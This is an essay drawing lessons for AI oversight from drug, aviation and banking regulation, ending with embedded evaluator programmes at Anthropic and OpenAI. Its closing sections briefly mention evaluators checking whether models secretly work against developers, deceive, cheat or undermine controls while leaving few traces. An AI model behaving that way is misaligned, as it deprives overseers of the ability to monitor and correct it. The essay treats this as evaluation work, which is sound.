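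### Why drug trials miss harms

Medicines face a stricter test before sale than cars or AI models do. A company must persuade the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a drug works and is safe enough, usually through trials that compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment. But a typical new drug has been tested in only a few thousand people when it is approved.

If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has a 74% chance of producing no cases. Once a million people take it, about 100 will have liver failure. Tests of AI models can miss rare failures for the same reason.

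Common harms can be even harder to notice, because the patients might have had them anyway. A doctor whose patient has a heart attack has little reason to suspect a painkiller. If 1% of patients have a heart attack each year and a drug doubles that rate, a one-year trial would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Trials also tend to exclude people who are very old, are pregnant or have several illnesses. Many last only months, while patients may take the drug for years. AI testing has similar gaps, since testers have days or weeks with a model and customers will use it in ways and combinations nobody tried.

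### Vioxx

The FDA approved Merck's arthritis painkiller Vioxx in May 1999. The drug was supposed to be gentler on the stomach than older painkillers, and a trial of about 8,000 patients, published in November 2000, confirmed that it was. But 0.4% of the patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller.

Merck argued that naproxen had protected the second group's hearts. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Merck was right. The published article also left out three heart attacks among the Vioxx patients. In 2005 the editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine* said that at least two of the authors had known about these in time to include them. The authors replied that the cases came after a preset cut-off date.

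FDA advisers discussed the risk in February 2001. At the time, the agency could not order a change to the drug's label and had to negotiate one with Merck. The information therefore did not appear on the label until April 2002, and Merck went on selling the drug.

The proof that Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes came from a trial testing whether it prevented growths in the colon. Merck gave the drug or a placebo to 2,586 people. Of those on Vioxx, 46 had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on the placebo. Merck stopped the trial and withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September 2004. By then more than 80 million people had taken it.

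The FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. They estimated the drug's risks from the records of 1.4 million patients of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health system, and applied those risks to national sales. The total is therefore rough, but even a much lower figure would be disastrous for a painkiller.

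In a December 2004 paper in *The Lancet*, Peter Jüni and colleagues pooled the Vioxx trials and found that the evidence of a higher heart attack risk was already convincing by the end of 2000, based on 52 heart attacks among about 21,000 patients. Merck disputed the analysis. If Jüni's group was right, there was already enough data by then, and the main failure was that nobody independent of Merck had both the job of combining the results and the power to act on them.

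### Watching a drug after approval

The FDA relies on two main sources of information about drugs in use. The older one is a database of suspected side effects, which receives around two million reports a year. Patients and doctors can choose to report to it, and companies must pass on serious and unexpected cases within 15 days.

Most side effects still go unreported, and the reports do not show how many people took the drug without trouble. Analysts therefore look for unusual proportions. If 20 of 400 reports about a new drug mention liver failure, that is 5%. If 1% of reports about all other drugs mention it, the ratio is

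(20 / 400) ÷ (1,000 / 100,000) = 5

Analysts use a ratio of 5 to decide where to look next. It does not mean that the drug makes liver failure five times as likely. News coverage might have prompted people to report liver failure, or doctors might give the drug to patients whose livers were already weak.

The FDA can investigate suspected side effects with Sentinel, a system that Congress told it to build after the painkiller Vioxx was withdrawn. Sentinel covers the insurance claims and health records of more than 100 million people. Insurers and hospitals put their data into a common format but keep it on their own computers. The FDA sends them a program to run on the data and gets back totals instead of patients' files. Because the records include people who had no side effects, the FDA can calculate how often a harm occurs. However, people who take a drug may differ from other patients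 in ways that the records do not capture.

The same law, passed in 2007, also gave the FDA stronger powers over drugs already on sale. The agency can order a company to run a new study or restrict how a drug is supplied, for example to specially trained doctors. If a company resists a new safety warning, the agency can order the change after roughly two and a half months. The Vioxx label change took 14 months. The FDA still cannot order the recall of most drugs, but it can withdraw approval after offering the company a hearing, and the health secretary can suspend a drug at once if it is an imminent hazard. Most companies withdraw a dangerous drug themselves when the FDA presses them.

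Regulators often use these powers. In a 2017 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 new drugs that the FDA had approved from 2001 to 2010. By early 2017, 71 (32%) had had at least one significant safety event. The median time from approval to a drug's first event was 4.2 years. There were 123 events: 61 new or stronger warnings of the most serious kind, 59 public safety alerts and three withdrawals.

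Only three of the 222 drugs left the market, and for most of the others that needed a later correction, the new information made a useful drug safer to use. So the corrections to a third of new drugs don't necessarily mean that the FDA approves drugs too easily, although drugs approved on early evidence or close to the agency's deadline did have more events. The study counts the regulator's actions, not injured patients, and it misses harm that nobody has noticed yet. For AI, the 4.2 years is more worrying than the share of drugs corrected, because few models stay in use that long.

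### What AI testing could borrow

NHTSA doesn't need Ford's permission to test its cars because it can buy them anonymously from dealers. AI testers can already open ordinary accounts, but they risk being banned, and a developer that recognises a tester's account can treat it differently. A law could let a public body test through unmarked accounts and protect those accounts from bans. This would cost little and would not require companies to hand over secrets, but it would not replace tests of models without safeguards.

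The EU now requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report serious incidents, and since January 2026 California has required large developers to report critical ones, generally within 15 days. Both rules leave more to the company's judgment than the car rule, under which a maker must report a crash if its software was on, whether or not it thinks the software was to blame. If an AI rule applies only when the company judges an incident serious, the company effectively decides whether to report. A better trigger would be an observable fact, such as an agent sending data to a system outside its task.

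Developers have better data on real use than car regulators do, since a record of a conversation often shows exactly what the product did. Privacy is the obstacle to sharing these records with a regulator. Sentinel suggests that a regulator could instead send OpenAI and Anthropic the same program, have each run it on its own records, and receive only totals. The regulator would then know how many attempted misuses the filters caught per million conversations, and whether that number changed after a repair. Someone would have to check that the companies ran the program honestly, and the program would miss anything nobody had thought to search for.

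*Checking the repair.* California's test of Volkswagen's update and NHTSA's query into Tesla's both began because the agencies did not take the companies' word that the faults were fixed. OpenAI could release GPT-5.5 without UK AISI's check of the final safeguards, whereas California could withhold approval of Volkswagen's new diesel models until the company answered its questions. But the Autopilot case shows that a regulator with the right to check a repair can still take years to reach a verdict. An AI regulator would need to set itself a deadline, because the repaired model may no longer be on sale after a year.

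### A changing product and no agreed measure of harm

Medicine regulators can combine years of evidence about a drug because a pill from 2004 contains the same chemical as a pill from 1999. AI testers don't have this advantage, however good the law is. OpenAI may change a model's instructions, filters and tools several times in a month, so last month's incidents may concern a product that no longer exists. Cars are starting to have this problem too, as Tesla's changes to its own repair show. NHTSA responded by asking for the exact software version in every crash, and AI developers could record the same for every incident. A regulator could then sort the evidence by version, but would have less of it for each one.

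The deeper problem is the lack of an agreed measure of harm from AI models. Car and drug regulators can count deaths, heart attacks and grams of pollutant per mile, and people who disagree about Autopilot still agree on what a crash is. No similar unit exists for how much a model helps someone who wants to make a weapon. That depends on what the person could have done without the model. The harm may also come years later or never, and a regulator that waited to count victims would act far too late.

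Other AI faults can be counted because each incident has a victim and a date. These include sexualised images of real people, stolen passwords and unauthorised changes to someone else's software. A reporting system could start with these, without waiting for agreement on how to measure the danger of a model's answer to a biology question.

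## Aircraft and banks: checking from inside the company

In American aviation and banking, some of the checking happens inside the company, whereas regulators of cars and medicines mostly examine products from outside. Many of the people who check a new Boeing aircraft for the government are Boeing employees, and at the largest banks, government examiners work in the bank's offices. Both arrangements have failed badly, for different reasons. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies, and Anthropic compared the role to that of a bank examiner.

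### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

A new type of airliner needs a certificate from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before it can carry passengers. The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a design, so Congress lets it delegate much of the work to manufacturers. At Boeing, employees called "authorized representatives" decide on the FAA's behalf whether a design meets the rules. An FAA office oversees them, but Boeing pays and manages them.

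There is a good case for delegation. Boeing's engineers know their aircraft better than any outsider could, and the FAA has delegated checks in some form for decades, during which flying became much safer. The weakness is that the representatives work for Boeing while checking its aircraft on the FAA's behalf. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, cites an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the representatives who responded, 39% said they had felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

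### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was an update of an aircraft that the FAA had first certified in 1967. Boeing was racing to match a new Airbus model and wanted to let pilots of older 737s fly the MAX without expensive simulator training. But the MAX had larger engines in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle of the oncoming air, so one faulty sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly when it wasn't needed.

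The committee's staff traced what people at Boeing knew and when.

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four authorized representatives knew about the test, and the staff found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
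- In 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. If they called it new, their minutes warned, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". A representative agreed to the plan.
- In 2015 a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The following year a representative raised concerns about faulty sensor data and repeated activation. Boeing did not deal with them properly, and the FAA did not hear about them.
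- In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speed. Hours later the company asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

In a settlement with prosecutors in January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them, Mark Forkner, in 2022.

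### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told the crew which switches would cut power to the system, and they landed safely. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log, and the next day another crew took off in the same aircraft without knowing about it. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

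In December the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. The agency had already told airlines to remind pilots how to respond, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. On 10 March 2019 the same fault brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

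### Was delegation to blame?

Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had followed the rules. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chair, replied that the aircraft "was compliant and not safe, and people died", Good Morning America reported. Delegation explains only some of what went wrong.

| Failure | Main cause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Representatives agreed to play down MCAS | Delegation | They worked for the company that would pay for extra checks and training |
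| Representatives did not pass on the simulator result or the sensor concerns | Both | They were well placed to tell the FAA, but no clear rule required it |
| The FAA let Boeing drop MCAS from the manual | Missing information | FAA staff made this decision themselves, without knowing about the redesign |
| FAA offices did not share what they knew about MCAS | Missing information | The agency held pieces of the picture in different places |
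| FAA managers overruled their own experts on Boeing designs, including lightning protection on the 787 | Neither | The experts had the facts and the managers sided with Boeing |
| The FAA let the MAX fly after the first crash | Neither | It had its own estimate of the danger |

Missing information was probably the more direct cause of the MCAS failures. Even if FAA engineers had done every check themselves, they could have made the same mistakes if they had only the documents Boeing chose to give them. But engineers who did not work for Boeing would have had less reason to keep quiet about a worrying simulator test. The last two rows show that better access would not be enough on its own, because more information would not have helped managers who were unwilling to act on it.

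### What Congress changed in 2020

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It kept delegation but changed the terms.

The FAA must now approve each representative individually and assign its own specialists to advise them. A manufacturer that interferes with a representative's work faces fines, and representatives can speak to the FAA directly. Before delegating checks on critical systems, the agency must review the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Manufacturers must also disclose any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command, and the law protects any of their employees who report safety problems.

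The disclosure duty addresses the problem in the MCAS case best because it doesn't depend on one employee's courage. The rules against interference are harder to enforce. In 2024 an expert panel set up under the law found that Boeing had reorganised the management of its representatives, which reduced the opportunities for retaliation. But managers could still retaliate through pay and through the rankings used to decide who loses work first. This will be hard to prevent as long as the manufacturer employs the people who check its aircraft.

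### Reports that pilots can make without punishment

Aviation has another source of inside information. In December 1974 a TWA flight hit a mountain near Washington, killing 92 people, after its crew misunderstood an instruction to approach the airport. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

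The FAA set up a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish anyone, took over the scheme. It became the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and the FAA pays for it. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send in around 100,000 reports a year. NASA's analysts read them, remove the names, warn the FAA and the industry about urgent dangers, and put many of the reports in a public database.

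Pilots use the system partly because it protects them. The FAA doesn't use the reports to punish people, except in cases involving an accident or a crime. If the agency learns of a mistake some other way, a pilot who reported it within ten days usually avoids a fine or suspension. The mistake must have been accidental, and the pilot must have no other recent violation. NASA sends back a dated slip as proof of the report.

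After the Lion Air crash, American pilots used NASA's aviation safety reporting system to complain about the Boeing 737 MAX. One captain called the flight manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". The complaint was accurate but did not get the aircraft grounded, because NASA can only forward reports. The system was also built for people who operate aircraft, not those who design them. A 2020 law told the FAA to create a confidential channel for its own engineers and inspectors.

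AI companies could use a reporting system like NASA's, since their engineers are often the first to see a model misbehave. Pilots mainly fear the regulator, which can promise not to punish them, but AI engineers are more likely to fear their employer, so they would also need a law against retaliation. California has had such a law for some AI safety staff since January 2026.

### How bank examiners get corrections made

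Bank examiners have much stronger powers than NASA. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, keeps teams of examiners at the largest ones. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, also assigns dedicated teams to big banking groups.

The law gives examiners access to all of a bank's records, from loan files to board papers, so they don't have to guess which document matters before asking for it, as outsiders often must. It also lets them question the bank's staff under oath. A bank can show examiners its lawyers' advice without losing the right to withhold it from everyone else.

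When they find a weakness, they usually go through these steps.

1. They send the bank a confidential finding, such as a "matter requiring attention", or "immediate attention" if it is serious.
2. The bank's board replies with a plan and a date for the correction.
3. The examiners check the correction before they close the finding.
4. If the bank does too little, the regulator can move to a private agreement, then to a public order. It can also fine the bank, limit its growth or remove its managers.

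The third step is most often missing from voluntary AI testing. The fourth gives a bank a reason to take the third seriously. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing after employees opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. It kept the limit until 2025, when it was satisfied with the bank's fixes.

Placing examiners inside a company does not guarantee effective oversight. The OCC had examiners working at Wells Fargo throughout the scandal, but its own 2017 review found that they had known of 700 whistleblower complaints about sales practices by early 2010 and had not followed them up properly.

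### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies in California, grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. It put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 frightened customers withdrew $42 billion, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. California's regulator closed the bank on the morning of 10 March.

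A Federal Reserve (2023) review led by Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, blamed the bank's managers first but also criticised the Fed's own supervisors. The supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and when they did find weaknesses, they did too little to make the bank fix them. Barr wrote that they "failed to take forceful enough action" (quoted in Zahn, 2023, *Federal Reserve says it 'failed'*).

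When the bank failed, it had 31 open findings, about three times as many as similar banks. In November 2021 supervisors had found serious flaws in how it planned for a sudden loss of deposits. By the summer of 2022 they were drafting a formal agreement to make the bank correct its faults, but more than seven months later they still had not delivered it.

Barr partly blamed an earlier policy change for making supervisors slower and less assertive. Bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* calls this one of the review's most interesting conclusions but also one of its most "nebulous". Randal Quarles, who was in charge of supervision when the policy changed, disputed that conclusion. It is hard to prove why supervisors hesitated, but the unfinished agreement is good evidence that they did.

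One possible answer is to make the response automatic. American law already requires regulators to restrict a bank whose capital falls below set levels. This rule did not help here because accounting rules let the bank leave about $15 billion of losses on its bonds out of its capital figures, so it still looked healthy by the official measure. An automatic rule for AI would have the same weakness if a model could pass the official test while a danger the test did not measure grew.

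The public learned about most of this too late. The Federal Reserve released the confidential findings only with its review, as the law firm Shearman notes. The reason for this secrecy is that a published warning of a bank run can start one. This reason doesn't apply to AI models, since customers who stop using a risky model don't make it more dangerous. AI evaluators have other reasons for secrecy, but those justify withholding particular facts, not whole findings.

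### Who pays the examiner

Banks pay most of the OCC's budget through compulsory fees. This spares taxpayers the expense and protects the agency from budget fights in Congress. A bank can't refuse to pay because it dislikes a finding, so the fees put less pressure on the agency than a company's payments put on a consultant.

The pressure to be lenient returns if a bank can choose its regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the Office of Thrift Supervision got more than a tenth of its fee income from one lender, Washington Mutual, and supervised it leniently. Another large lender, Countrywide, left the OCC for the same agency in 2007. Washington Mutual collapsed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the agency. Independent funding removes one reason to be lenient, but it does not guarantee firm supervision. The Federal Reserve funds itself mainly from interest on its investments, yet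 its supervisors were too slow to act at Silicon Valley Bank.

Examiners who work inside a bank face pressure to defer to it. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. One supervisor told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." To limit capture, regulators move examiners between banks, and the law bars senior examiners from working for a bank they supervised until a year after they leave the regulator.

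### Six evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and cited bank supervisors as a precedent. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first team, from METR, which had already tested the company's models. Six METR staff now have desks and equipment at Anthropic. They can use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require them to remove some sensitive information, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) explains.

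METR published its first results three weeks later. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

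This makes the report more honest but leaves readers with little they can check. They have to trust METR's judgement on evidence that METR itself says often had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic had a serious reason for the redactions, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could worsen the danger under study. A public body with security clearance could have seen the full evidence and given a second opinion without publishing it.

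METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts the company's view that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The FAA needed to hear this kind of disagreement from Boeing's representatives. However, METR cannot require Anthropic to treat the threshold as crossed, so the company decides what to do next.

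### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise in September. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, each with a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic.

| Assessor | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), with a test of its monitoring planned |
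| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of the pilot in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning and many records of earlier tests. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce can publish which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce writes that the access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

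OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models. The ban on publishing those results could hide the most important findings, because developers use their strongest models internally before anyone outside can. The OpenAI Foundation board's safety committee will get the full report, so people who oversee the company would still learn of findings about internal models. But the committee is not part of a government, and the public would not know what it had read.

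Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, in which six people worked inside OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

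That rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but another restriction is harder to defend. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer worried about a model would have to expect the company to find out. Aviation's reporting system grew because pilots did not face that risk. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, also pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

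Mowshowitz thinks the assessors were well chosen and is glad that OpenAI did this voluntarily, but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. Its terms support that view. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Such work may make the models safer, but it is not an outside check.

### An examiner without powers

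| | Bank examiner | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who lets them in | The law | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What they can see | Any record | Nearly everything the company's risk team can | Selected models and records |
| Who funds the work | Compulsory fees or the central bank | Donors, with some computing from developers | Varies; Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing |
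| What they can publish | Almost nothing about a particular bank | Conclusions, with redactions | Mostly reports, with redactions and other limits |
| What they can order | Corrections and limits on business | Nothing | Nothing |

METR can't force a company to correct a fault, as a bank examiner can, but it can tell the public about the fault, which an examiner usually can't. Publicity puts pressure on companies that want customers and politicians to trust them, but that pressure is weakest where the company can redact the evidence.

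Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison with bank supervision, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. An accountant with such ties might have to give up an audit. This criticism came a month before METR's team started work and seems too harsh in light of METR's public disagreement with Anthropic in November. But Gyges is right about METR's authority, because although METR is funded by donations and Anthropic can't cut its income, Anthropic could end the access that makes METR's reports valuable.

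The evaluators are still more independent than Boeing's representatives, because the company they examine doesn't employ them. Their presence should also reduce the amount of missing information, since an evaluator who can search a company's records may find the equivalent of the 2012 simulator test without waiting for someone to mention it. That is more likely at Anthropic than at OpenAI, which selects most of the records its evaluators see.

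Even a fully independent evaluator of AI models would have few rules to apply. Bank examiners can compare a bank's capital with a legal minimum, and FAA engineers have detailed design standards. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature because there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra wants companies to publish more evidence so that researchers can develop standards. That would help, but Anthropic's redactions show how much of the best evidence a company may withhold.

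Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a practical substitute, in which the developer makes specific safety claims and evaluators try to disprove them. One of the claims at OpenAI is that models have not tried to undermine their developers' controls during internal use. A single clear counterexample would disprove this. Finding none in four months would be weaker evidence, because the records may be incomplete and a careful model might leave few traces. Evaluators can still test such a claim, unlike a general assurance that a model is safe.

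The SAFE AI Act, a bill before Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, and the companies could not remove them. Silicon Valley Bank could not remove its supervisors either, and they had full access and the power to demand corrections, but the bank still failed with 31 findings open. A law like this should therefore set a deadline for fixing each serious finding and, if the deadline is missed, require the regulator to act or publicly explain why it has not.
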